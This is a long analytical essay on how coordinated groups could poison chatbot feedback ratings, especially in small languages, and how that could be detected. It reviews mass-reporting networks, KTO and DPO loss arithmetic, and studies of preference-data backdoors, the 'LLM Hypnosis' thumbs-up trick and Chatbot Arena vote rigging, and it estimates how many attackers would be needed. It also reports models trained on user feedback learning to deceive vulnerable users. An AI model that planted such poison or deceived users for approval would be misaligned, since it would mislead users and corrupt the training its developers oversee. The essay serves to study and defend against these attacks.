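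Gleicher didn't blame the Vietnamese state in his announcement. However, the government admits to running an online unit called Force 47, and PGI's *Emerging Harms* (2022), an investigation for Meta, linked the unit to similar campaigns. PGI's investigators got into a private Facebook group with 16,400 members. Ordinary members proposed people to report, moderators approved the targets and explained what to report them for, and the group celebrated when a target lost their account. PGI's findings suggested that military employees ran the main groups, while volunteers did most of the daily work.

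Meta found similar tactics in Indonesia and India. *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues, 2022) describes an Indonesian network of about 2,800 accounts, groups and pages that falsely reported people, mainly within the country's Wahhabi Muslim community. Its members replaced letters with numbers when writing about their targets to make the posts harder to detect. In India, members of a network of about 300 accounts harassed activists, comedians and actors whose posts they considered offensive to Hindus. When a target deleted a post, members congratulated each other on a "successful raid".

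These campaigns mostly involved people attacking others in their own country. The same was true of covert influence operations, which use false identities to mislead the public. Meta's *Recapping Our 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (2022) reports that the company removed 52 such networks in 2021, most of which targeted domestic audiences. A company that watches only for foreign interference would therefore miss many of the people most likely to attack a regional feedback stream. Local people also know the language and can tell which answers would help their side.

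### Four kinds of organiser

The table groups these cases by who organised them. The boundaries are rough.

| Organiser and motive | Examples | Numbers | Persistence | Accounts | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous crowds, out of anger or for fun | Reviews of *Devotion*; rude replies taught to SimSimi in Thailand | Vary with public interest | Often fades when people lose interest | Mostly real | A sudden burst after a news story or an online joke |
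| Organised volunteers, for a national, religious or political cause | Votes against and for *The Promise*; harassment network in India | About 300 accounts in India; 55,126 one-star votes by October 2016 | Weeks or months, and the group can return | Mostly real, with some duplicates | Calls to action on forums; extreme votes |
| Paid click farms, for money | Fake trends in Turkey | 108,682 accounts in just over four years | Years, with replacement accounts | Fake and hijacked | Posts at the same moment; the same accounts serving unrelated customers |
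| State-linked networks, to silence critics or spread propaganda | Force 47 in Vietnam | 16,400 members in one private group | Years | Real and duplicate, with some fakes | Official statements; shared administrators and email addresses |

A campaign can belong to more than one row. Force 47 apparently combines paid organisers with willing volunteers. Some Russian media presented a troll farm that Meta removed in 2022 as a popular patriotic movement, but Meta (2022) said the evidence suggested it hadn't attracted substantial genuine support. A political party might also hire a click farm to start a campaign that its supporters then continue for free.

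Which defences would work depends on who is behind a campaign. Requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person would hinder someone who runs 10,000 accounts, but it wouldn't stop thousands of real people who agree on what to report. Looking for bursts of activity would help against an angry crowd, but less against volunteers who contribute a little every week. In a small language, a few such volunteers can have influence for years, as nationalist editors did on Croatian Wikipedia.

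### Do these groups now target AI models?

Some people are openly trying to corrupt AI models by publishing false text rather than through user feedback. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members write false stories in the style of ordinary posts, hoping AI companies will collect them. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the broader aim as feeding future models enough bad material to make them unreliable.

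The group's best-known success was a set of posts claiming that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026. For a while, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the claim to people who asked whether he was dead. Search summaries normally draw on pages found when the user searches, so this was probably retrieval poisoning. Reddit told AdNews that it hadn't acted against the group because the posts were clearly satire. The group's follower count is a poor guide to how many people write the posts, since anyone can follow a Reddit group out of curiosity.

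Covert political operations have used chatbots too, mainly as writing tools. OpenAI said in June 2025 that it had disrupted ten malicious operations in three months, four of them probably from China, as Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reported. A year later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two more groups of accounts probably run from China. One group wrote comments claiming data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills, and the other criticised American tariffs. OpenAI banned the accounts and found no evidence that the data-centre campaign had spread much beyond its own posts.

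The people behind these accounts disguised where they were from. According to OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026), those writing about data centres instructed ChatGPT in Chinese and asked for posts written as if by Americans from various backgrounds. According to OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), the tariff group used VPNs, which hide a user's location. They wanted to influence social media readers, and OpenAI doesn't report any attempt to change how ChatGPT answered other users.

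The Reddit group and the operations OpenAI describes are not evidence of a campaign using ratings, and neither is the main defence Meta describes. Meta filters content from known influence operations out of its AI training data, which helps against planted text but wouldn't remove a thumbs-down from an ordinary-looking user.

The groups in the table might find chatbot ratings less attractive than their existing targets. People who voted against *The Promise* could watch its score fall, and the Indian network could see its targets delete posts. A Turkish customer could tell from the trends list within minutes whether an attack had worked. Someone who rates a chatbot's answers gets no such confirmation, because any effect could take months to appear and would be hard to trace to the ratings. Crowds would probably get bored, and click farms would struggle to prove to customers that they had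 delivered anything.

State-linked groups and committed volunteers have more reason to be patient. Force 47 has kept people reporting the same kinds of critics for years, and political operators already use chatbots in their daily work. The Chinese operators could have clicked thumbs-down whenever ChatGPT gave an answer they disliked, at least until OpenAI banned them. No public evidence shows that they did so in an organised way.

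## How can people who only rate answers change what a model says?

Raters can change a model by approving the answer they want whenever the model produces it. Training then makes that answer more likely, including in other people's conversations. In the main experiment on this, prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings were enough to make small models prefer false claims in multiple-choice tests. The models rarely gave those claims in response to open questions, but they did start to write insecure code.

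### Why ratings seemed harmless

SimSimi's users typed replies for the chatbot to use. People who only rate a chatbot can't do that, so it seems they can only choose among things the model would say anyway.

*LIMA* (2023), which describes a model trained on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, proposed the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from its initial training on huge amounts of text, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with users. If that is right, hostile ratings might make a chatbot ruder or more flattering, but they wouldn't change what it presents as fact.

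The hypothesis is hard to test because it is vague. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), its terms, such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", are not precisely defined, so supporters have offered quite different kinds of evidence and critics have attacked their own readings of it. Studies of models' internals don't settle the matter either. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this later training and found that they still stored facts in the same places but had also developed new representations of knowledge.

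Other work suggests that ratings affect more than style. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) used DPO, which trains directly on pairs of answers, to make models more accurate. The same method could presumably make them less accurate. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. Even without an attacker, the models learned to manipulate and deceive users for approval. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to this, the models still learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

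### What one thumbs-up does

KTO, the method that learns from single thumbs, turns each rating into a number called a loss. The loss is lower when the model fits the rating better, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. For one rating, the formula from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, comes to this at its default weights:

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = 1-\sigma\big(f\,\beta\,(r-z_0)\big), \qquad r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

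- $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the model's answer.
- $f$ is the rating, +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy from before this round of training.
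- $r$ is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two. It is zero if the answer is as likely as before and positive if it has become more likely.
- $z_0$ measures how far the model has drifted from the reference model across all its possible answers to the prompt (the Kullback–Leibler divergence).
- $\beta$ controls how quickly further change stops paying off. The usual value is 0.1.
- $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

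The full formula also has separate weights for thumbs-up and thumbs-down, both of which are 1 by default.

Suppose a prompt leaves the model equally likely to give answer A or B, and a user gives A a thumbs-up. At the start the model is identical to its frozen copy, so $r$ and $z_0$ are both 0 and the loss is 0.5. If A's probability rose to 60%, $r$ would be log(0.6/0.5), or 0.182, $z_0$ would be 0.020, and the loss would fall to 0.496. Because raising A's probability lowers the loss, even slightly, training moves the model towards A.

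How much ratings change a model's answers depends on the training settings. In one toy model, training adjusts only the log-odds of answer A against answer B, with a step size of 1. One thumbs-up raises the probability of A from 50% to 50.3%, and a hundred raise it to about 72%.

If A starts at 1% instead, a hundred thumbs-up raise it to about 10%, but a rater would have to ask roughly 10,000 times to see A a hundred times. Approving an answer the model already gives almost every time changes very little, because its probability can hardly rise further. Ratings therefore have the most effect on prompts where the model is undecided.

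In KTO, ratings have less effect once an answer's probability has moved very far from the reference model's in either direction, which Ethayarajh and colleagues think helps KTO ignore mistaken ratings. At the start of training, however, every answer still has its original probability, so a false rating counts as much as an honest one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a rating's effect halves only after the probability has changed by a factor of about 45 million. Long answers can reach that point because small changes to each word's probability multiply.

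### Training on pairs of answers

The formula for DPO, from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, compares two values of $r$, which is defined as before. $r_w$ is the value for the answer the rater preferred, and $r_l$ is the value for the one the rater rejected:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_w-r_l)\big)$$

If a user prefers answer A to answer B and the model starts with a 50% probability of giving each, the training loss is 0.693. Raising A's probability to 60% and lowering B's to 40% reduces the loss to 0.673. Rafailov and colleagues show that each update is meant to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and that it gives the most weight to pairs the model has learned to rank the wrong way round.

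However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can improve even when the model gives A less often. Suppose A falls to 40% and B falls to 20%, while other answers take up the remaining 40%. The loss is then 0.659, which is better than in the example where A rose.

That may be why a DPO attack can appear to succeed in training but have little effect in use. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an attempt to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a certain word or topic comes up. The model was meant to become negative about AI whenever a prompt concerned it. When 10% of the training pairs were poisoned, two models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of the poisoned pairs. On new prompts, one produced such answers 30% of the time and the other only 7%.

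### Why honest ratings on other subjects don't cancel a campaign

A rating on one prompt also affects the answers to others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a formula for how training on one prompt shifts the answer to another. The shift depends on the step size, the direction in which training pushes the model, and a term for how similarly the two prompts rely on the model's parameters. This last term would probably be large for two questions about the same border dispute and close to zero for a question about the dispute and one about pasta.

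Suppose a campaign gets 100 people to approve the same false claim. Each rating pushes the model one unit towards the claim, for a total of 100 units. Another 10,000 people rate answers about cooking, homework and football, and each of their ratings moves the model a hundredth of a unit towards or away from the claim, at random. Most of these small pushes cancel, leaving a total of about one unit in either direction. The campaign therefore causes almost all the model's movement on the false claim with about 1% of the ratings.

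Adding honest data doesn't make each poisoned rating weaker. Training usually processes data in fixed-size batches, so a larger dataset means more batches, and the model still trains on every poisoned rating.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes the effect of a preferred answer in direct preference optimisation (DPO) as highly localised, so in a diverse dataset one can reasonably ignore the contribution from other examples. Each rejected answer has only a weak effect on other prompts, but many together can have a substantial one, so unrelated feedback isn't always harmless.

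Honest ratings on the same subject work against the poisoned ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues analysed what happens when raters disagree about the same two answers. For DPO, their result implies that full training multiplies the model's original odds of A over B by $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer A. If the model starts out undecided, $\beta$ is 0.1 and 55% of raters prefer A, the model ends up giving A about 88% of the time. Training normally stops well before that point, but the formula shows how a narrow majority could have a large effect. It also shows how a model's existing preferences can protect it. If 60% of raters prefer A, the model would still favour B if it had originally preferred B by more than 58 to 1.

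In a small language, though, there may be few honest ratings on the disputed subject to push back with.

### The "LLM Hypnosis" experiment

Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether one ordinary user could plant false information in this way. The attacker could write prompts and click thumbs up or down, but couldn't edit the model's answers, add examples directly to the training data or change how the training worked.

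Raters can't write the model's answers, so the team used a prompt that gives the model a true statement and a false one and asks it to pick one at random. When the model picks the false statement, the attacker gives it a thumbs-up. This resembles the "repeat after me" trick that people played on Tay, except that the false statement then enters the training data as the model's own answer, along with the positive rating.

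Asking for a random choice also keeps the model's answer uncertain, and a rating has the most effect when the answer is uncertain. In a stronger version of the attack, the prompt also included the question that ordinary users would later ask, so that the model would associate the false statement with that question.

The experiments used models with 7 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind the major chatbots. Most of the training used a model called Zephyr. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, of which 10% were poisoned. The rest came from a public preference dataset and stood in for ordinary users' feedback. Training with a method called KTO took less than an hour on a single specialised chip.

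The team gave each model questions with one true and one false answer, and counted how often it assigned the false one a higher probability. They no longer used the prompts that asked for a random choice. On questions about an invented animal, the original model chose the false claim 5% of the time. After the attack, it did so 51% of the time, or 65% with a stronger version of the attack. The figure was 97% when the attacker could write the training answers directly, so limiting the attacker to ratings weakened the attack but didn't stop it.

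A model choosing at random would score 50% on such a test, so the 51% result suggests that the model had stopped favoring the true claim, not that it had firmly adopted the false one.

The team also planted false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the US stock market in one day. The poisoned model chose the false headlines 80.7% of the time, compared with 34% for an unpoisoned model. The 34% rate was probably so high because small models often guess wrongly about financial news. In both experiments, the models' scores on a short general-knowledge test stayed about the same, so a company that checked only for lost ability would have missed the poisoning.

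### How much honest feedback diluted the attack

The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. In the revised paper, Hilel and colleagues report that the model still chose the false news 73% of the time when they mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones.

The 73% figure is somewhat uncertain because an earlier version of the paper gave it for 1,000 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones. The attack may therefore have needed ten times as many ratings as the revised version implies. The earlier version also reported 85% for 1,000 poisoned examples and 2,000 clean ones, so five times as much clean data reduced the attack's success by only 12 percentage points, which still supports the main finding.

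The team's explanation, which is a hypothesis, is that the poisoned ratings all push the model in one direction, while the clean ratings are mostly unrelated to the poisoned ones. The team didn't measure these pushes directly.

The choice of clean data also favoured the attacker. Zephyr's developers had already trained the model on that dataset, so Hilel and colleagues expected the data to have little further effect. The data simulated feedback on unrelated subjects, with nobody clicking thumbs-down on the false headlines. The experiment therefore shows that a company can't rely on the volume of other feedback to counteract a campaign, but it doesn't show how well honest users could counteract one by rating the false headlines down.

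### What the models said in open-ended answers

Multiple-choice questions show the model the false claim, but most users just ask a question and read the answer. In that setting, the attack on facts mostly failed. The team tried training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, with 10%, 30% and 40% of the examples poisoned. For both the invented animal and the false news, the models reverted to the answers they would have given before the attack.

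The false claims began to appear only with far more poisoned examples. In a preliminary experiment where half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, just 16% of answers repeated or reflected the planted content. A conference poster by Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues, also titled *LLM Hypnosis*, reports lower rates for large amounts of data, 11% for the invented animal and 8% for the false news.

Another language model, GPT-4o, judged these answers, and it could count hints of influence as well as outright repetition. For the open-ended tests, the team also trained with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) one-fifth as large and went through the data three times instead of once, partly to stop the model from collapsing. This gentler training might explain some of the gap between the two kinds of test. It also casts doubt on the multiple-choice results, because models trained at the higher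 rate might not have been able to write normal answers. The general-knowledge test wouldn't necessarily have shown this problem, since it doesn't ask for free writing.

Insecure code was the exception. The team rewarded programs that fetched data from a cryptocurrency exchange without checking that they had connected to the real exchange, which would let someone intercept the data. With the standard 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, 60% of the model's solutions to open coding problems had this flaw. In the two-choice test, the model picked the insecure program 53% of the time, compared with at most 3% before the attack. The earlier version of the paper reported the same 53% for 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000, so it isn't certain how few poisoned examples were enough.

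Hilel and colleagues suggest that code was easier because the model already knew both ways of writing it, so the ratings only had to change which one it used by default. With the invented animal, the ratings had to replace the model's existing answer with something new.

If that explanation is right, the experiment may understate the risk of political slant. A chatbot can already describe a border dispute in several ways, using either country's place names or putting either side's grievances first. A campaign would only need to make one of these versions more common, which is closer to changing a coding habit than to inventing an animal. But the experiment didn't test political slant, and what works for code may not work for disputed place names.

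Writing the training text is a much more powerful way to plant a false claim than rating answers. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) trained small models directly on a mixture of true and false statements, about 30% of them false. One system, which kept whatever was most surprising, later repeated 98% of the false claims about real facts in free answers. But when the researchers reworded the questions, none of their systems gave the false answer more than 37% of the time.

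### Weaker results with DPO

The team repeated the invented-animal attack with DPO, again using 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The figures were 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended answers. It is unclear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase over the original model. Hilel and colleagues call the effects comparable to KTO's, but on either reading they are far below the 65% that the stronger attack achieved with KTO.

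This is still some evidence that the weakness isn't unique to KTO. It also means the choice of training method could matter a lot, and that the headline results apply to one particular method. The revised *LLM Hypnosis* concludes in its abstract that preference tuning can make "durable knowledge-level updates". That seems too strong for the factual claims, because a model that picks a falsehood from a list but gives its old answer when asked directly has changed in a way most users wouldn't notice.

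### What nobody has tested

The study's biggest gap is that the team did not train a large commercial model on the poisoned ratings. They tried only the prompting step on GPT-5, which produced the false statement 43% of the time, compared with 47% and 68% for the two small models. So a much larger model will also make the random choice, at least in short tests. It is unknown whether training on those answers would change it as much. A larger model might retain established facts better, or it might learn more from each example.

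The experiments also left out the reward model that many companies use between users' ratings and the chatbot's training. At Meta, hearts made up only part of the training score, so a false claim would have to raise the combined score to spread.

Companies also filter their data, and the team couldn't examine commercial safeguards. Meta's character team discards near-duplicate prompts, which might remove most of a batch an attacker made from one template. An unusual request to choose between two statements would also be fairly easy to spot. An attacker could vary the wording or rate answers to ordinary questions instead, but the experiments don't show how much of the effect would remain.

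No real users took part, so the study doesn't show whether hundreds of people would follow instructions carefully enough, or how many others would rate the same subject honestly. The published examples are in English, and the team didn't repeat the attack in any other language. The model's answers might be easier to change in a language it handles less well, but it might also be worse at following the attacker's prompt.

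## How few people would it take in a small language?

A few dozen people might be enough if a company trained on a small language's ratings separately, but tens of thousands might be too few if it trained on every language's ratings together. The range is wide partly because researchers disagree about whether successful poisoning depends on the poison share, which is the fraction of the training examples that the attacker supplied, or on the absolute number of poisoned examples.

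If an attack must poison 1% of a dataset, it needs 100 examples in a dataset of 10,000 but 100,000 in a dataset of 10 million, so speakers of large languages are much safer. If it instead needs 250 examples whatever the size of the dataset, honest ratings in other languages offer no protection. The experiments that support each view used English data, and none used real users' ratings of a deployed chatbot.

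### Attacks measured by share

Early studies of poisoned preference data mostly reported their results as shares of the data. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered an attacker who is paid by a company to compare answers. The attacker writes a harmful request, adds the word "SUDO" at the end, and picks the more harmful of two answers. If the attack works, the finished chatbot obeys harmful requests from anyone who types "SUDO" and refuses them from everyone else. A chatbot user who chooses between two answers has much the same power.

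Rando and Tramèr simulated this on two versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, by altering a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212, was enough to mislead the reward model. When a request contained "SUDO", it scored the safer answer higher only 44% of the time, down from 75%. The chatbot was harder to corrupt, probably because it learns from new answers that the attacker never sees. Its backdoor appeared only when they poisoned about 5%, or roughly 2,100 comparisons.

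An attack limited to one topic, murder, needed only 3%, although it worked less well on other harmful topics. A campaign about a single border dispute would be similarly narrow.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tested an attacker who could only swap which of two answers was marked as better. They swapped 5% of the labels used to train a reward model for LLaMA-7B, so that longer answers won more often. The chatbot's average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (words or parts of words), and its answers were longer than the unpoisoned model's on 73% of prompts. However, the attacker had to see the whole dataset to choose the most useful comparisons to swap. When the team chose at random among comparisons where the longer answer had lost, the poisoned model's answers were longer on only 57% of prompts. The 57% figure is the better guide to what a crowd of users could do, since they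 can't see anyone else's ratings.

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested a more powerful attacker, who could insert ready-made answers that praised or criticised a target, such as Pfizer, Shell or refugees. The team added 3,500 poisoned pairs to one dataset (1% of the total) and 2,000 to another (just under 5%), then trained FLAN-T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. Of 24 attacks, 18 worked, meaning at least 10% of answers mentioned the target in the intended tone. Criticism was harder to plant than praise. In ten of the 12 attempts to plant praise, at least 95% of answers praised the target, which any user would notice.

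The larger of these two datasets came from upvotes and downvotes on Reddit. A group that coordinated its votes could therefore have influenced the dataset without editing the file.

Baumgärtner and colleagues added poisoned answers to the training examples for both the chatbot and the reward model. They concluded that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only if the chatbot already mentioned the target in the intended tone in more than 5.3% of its answers. People who only rate a chatbot face much the same limit.

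### Why one threshold doesn't fit every model

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the same attacks on 22 models trained with DPO. In one set of tests, they poisoned 3% of the data to make each model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?" Averaged over the four subjects, mentions rose by less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the least resistant. Larger models weren't consistently safer. Results also varied by subject within a single model. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, mentions of Trump rose by 86 points, but mentions of Tesla rose by only 6.

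Fu and colleagues also found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and the size of the effect, which suggests that the effect grows gradually, with no sharp threshold. A figure such as 5% is therefore only the share at which researchers clearly saw the effect of one attack on one model.

The choice of examples can matter as much as their number. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, poisoned the same dataset as Rando and Tramèr but trained three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO. When they chose comparisons at random, they had to poison 4–5% of the data, about the same as with a reward model. When they chose the comparisons that most influenced training, 0.5% had a similar effect. Ordinary users couldn't easily do this, because they would first have to train a model on the clean data to find those comparisons,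 and the best choices for one model were mostly different from those for another.

Both of those figures are for backdoors, which are activated by a trigger word. Without a trigger, the attack needed about 25% of the data even with specially chosen comparisons, which Pathmanathan and colleagues considered impractical. A national campaign might need less, because it would have to change answers on only one dispute, while that attack tried to make the model harmful on every subject. The campaign would also want to change the answers that everyone gets, not just those of people who know a secret word. The name of the disputed region, or the language itself, could make this possible by acting as a trigger that ordinary users type without knowing it.

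The evidence for topics as triggers is mixed. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, where the trigger was the topic of AI, the attack only partly carried over to new prompts. The poisoned models still improved on an ordinary benchmark, so a developer who looked only at that score would have had no reason to suspect the data.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried to find the poison with three kinds of anomaly detection. They looked for unusual patterns in how the model represented each example, grouped examples by how they would change the model, and removed the examples that the model fitted worst. All three methods missed most of the poison. The groups made up mainly of poison contained only one to five examples each. When the researchers instead removed the examples that the model fitted best, they caught 60% of the specially chosen poison, but this didn't work well on random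 poison.

Wang and colleagues tried a similar filter, removing the 5% of examples that the model fitted worst. Their poisoned model still wrote longer answers on 65% of prompts, down from 73%, and it gave harmful answers slightly more often. At least in these tests, swapped labels didn't stand out from honest ones. Honest raters often disagree about which answer is better, so a false rating can look like ordinary disagreement.

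### Attacks measured by number

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, challenged the practice of measuring poison as a share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models more text, as developers normally do. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

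The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

They found much the same when they gave finished models further training on example answers. In one test they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to reply in German when a prompt contained a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The size of each training step mattered more. In datasets of 1,000 examples, making the steps 16 times larger cut the number needed from 90 to 20.

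If these numbers applied to ratings, 50 people who each rated five answers could supply 250 poisoned examples. But there are reasons to doubt that they do. In Souly and colleagues' study, the attacker wrote the text that the model learned from, whereas a rater only approves or rejects the model's own text. The behaviours studied were also very simple, and Anthropic, which took part in the research, limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Making a chatbot subtly favour one country's account of a war is more complicated and might need more examples.

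The triggers were also strings that ordinary users would almost never type, such as three invented Latin words. The clean data had no examples of other ways to respond to them, so adding more of it did little to weaken the attack. But honest users do ask about border disputes, and their ratings could contradict the campaign's.

Souly and colleagues also found that training on contradictory examples can weaken an attack. They took GPT-3.5 models that they had poisoned with 90 or 180 examples and trained them on German questions with English answers, the opposite of the planted behaviour. About 100 of these examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, a far larger effect than that of tens of thousands of examples on other subjects.

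Timing also mattered. When all the poison came at the start of the extra training, later clean examples mostly removed its effect. In separate tests, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch of training data contained more of them, perhaps because the model learns from repeated updates. If ratings work the same way, volunteers who submit a few every week could have more effect than a crowd that submits the same number in one day.

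Rando and Tramèr took one result as a sign that the share of poisoned examples matters more than their number. Two passes through data that was 3% poisoned produced a weaker attack than one pass at 5%, even though the model saw more poison. But seeing an example twice isn't the same as seeing two different examples, and they never varied the size of the dataset. Hilel and colleagues did vary it in their "LLM Hypnosis" experiment and found that the number mattered more, but their clean ratings were mostly about unrelated subjects.

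Perhaps the number of poisoned examples matters most when nobody else is rating the same subject, and their share matters when other people are. That would reconcile the findings, and the relevant share would be the campaign's share of ratings on the disputed topic, not of the whole dataset. Later research hasn't settled the point. For example, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies attacks on a fixed set of comparisons, whereas a deployed chatbot keeps receiving new ratings, both honest and dishonest.

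### What fake profiles do to recommendations

Websites that recommend films or products have a similar problem. An attacker can create accounts with invented ratings, called fake profiles, to raise a target's score (a push attack) or lower it (a nuke attack). The attacker usually gives each profile ratings for some other items too, partly to make it look normal and partly because many recommenders predict what a user will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes.

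Researchers usually express the attack size as the number of fake profiles relative to real ones. They measure the result as the prediction shift, the average change in the system's predicted rating for the target.

Fake ratings shift an item's average most when it has few ratings. If a film has ten ratings that average three stars and an attacker adds ten five-star ratings, the average rises to 4. If the film already had 1,000 ratings, the average would rise only to 3.02. On a site with 10,000 users, the attack size is 0.1% in both cases, so attack size alone doesn't show how much damage an attack would do.

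A site can reduce the problem by pulling an item's score towards a typical value until the item has plenty of ratings. If the site added 50 imaginary three-star ratings to every film, the same attack would move the first film's score only from 3 to 3.29. However, an excellent film would also take longer to reach the score it deserves.

A language model's existing preferences give it similar protection, but it doesn't keep a separate average for each topic, so the effect of ten extra thumbs-up is harder to calculate.

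### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

A closer case involves votes on chatbots' answers. The website Chatbot Arena, like the French government's compar:IA, asks visitors to vote between two unnamed models. It uses the votes to rank the models, and a high rank is valuable publicity. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) studied how many dishonest votes it would take to raise a model's rank.

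The obvious method is to work out when the target model is one of the two in a contest, for instance with software that recognises its style, and vote for it. But the site had more than 190 models, so each appeared in about 1% of contests. Huang and colleagues, cited by Min and colleagues, found that moving up one place this way would take more than 10,000 votes for a low-ranked model and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one.

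Min and colleagues found a method that needs far fewer votes. The site calculates all the models' scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's score. For example, the target's score rises if a model it has often beaten wins a vote against another model. The attacker identifies both models in every contest and votes for the result that most helps the target.

To avoid corrupting the real ranking, the team tested this offline on about 1.7 million past votes for 129 models. A few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank. In one simulation, about 27,000 new honest votes moved a small Microsoft model up one place, while rigging moved it up 15 places.

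Chatbot Arena already looked for bots and unusual voting patterns, and it discarded votes when an answer revealed which model had written it. Daily limits for each internet address could stop someone who needs 10,000 votes, but they would do less against an attack that needs only hundreds, because 100 people could cast five votes each. Min and colleagues warned the site in September 2024 and tested several defences, but concluded that it needed stronger ones.

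The study shows that a few hundred votes among 1.7 million can visibly affect the rankings if the attacker chooses them well. But ranks can change easily when models have nearly equal scores. No model trained on these votes, so the study doesn't show that the same number of ratings would change a chatbot's answers.

### A worked example

Suppose a company collects 10 million honest ratings in large languages and 5,000 in a small one. Only 50 of those 5,000 concern a particular border dispute. An organiser then persuades 200 people to each rate five answers about the dispute, adding 1,000 ratings. Some of the networks that Meta has removed were larger than this group of 200.

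The campaign supplies 0.01% of all the company's ratings, which hardly anyone would notice. But it supplies 17% of the ratings in the small language (1,000 out of 6,000) and 95% of that language's ratings about the dispute (1,000 out of 1,050).

The table shows how many people it would take to reach thresholds from the experiments if each person gave five ratings. The first column of results assumes that the company trains on the small language separately, and the second assumes that it trains on all its ratings together.

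| Threshold | People needed, small language alone | People needed, all languages together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of ratings (specially chosen examples) | 5 | 10,000 |
| 3% (backdoor on one topic) | 31 | 62,000 |
| 5% (general backdoor) | 53 | 105,000 |
| 25% (no trigger, specially chosen examples) | 333 | 667,000 |
| 250 examples, whatever the total | 50 | 50 |

These are rough figures, not predictions. The 0.5% row is especially unrealistic for ordinary users, who can't find the most influential examples. The 200 people in the example would pass every threshold except 25% in the small language, but only the lowest threshold if all languages were counted together.

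### How extra weight for small languages changes the result

A company might train on all languages together but give small ones extra weight so that the model doesn't neglect them. Developers of multilingual models often do this when they select text for initial training. One common rule is to sample each language in proportion to the amount of text in it, raised to a power below one, such as 0.3. It isn't publicly known whether any large company does the same with users' ratings.

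If we treat the large languages as a single group, the small language's share of training becomes:

$$\frac{6{,}000^{0.3}}{10{,}000{,}000^{0.3}+6{,}000^{0.3}}=\frac{13.6}{125.9+13.6}\approx 9.7\%$$

The campaign supplied a sixth of the small language's ratings, so with the extra weight its ratings make up about 1.6% of the training data instead of 0.01%. If the company drew 100,000 ratings for training, about 1,600 would come from the campaign, with some used more than once, compared with about ten without the extra weight. The rule therefore increases both the number and the share of poisoned examples, which helps the campaign whichever matters more.

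The result depends heavily on how the company groups its languages. If the 10 million ratings came equally from ten languages, and the company weighted each language separately, the campaign's share would be only 0.35%, though that is still about 350 of the 100,000 ratings. Adding many other small languages would lower the share further, because they would get extra weight too.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

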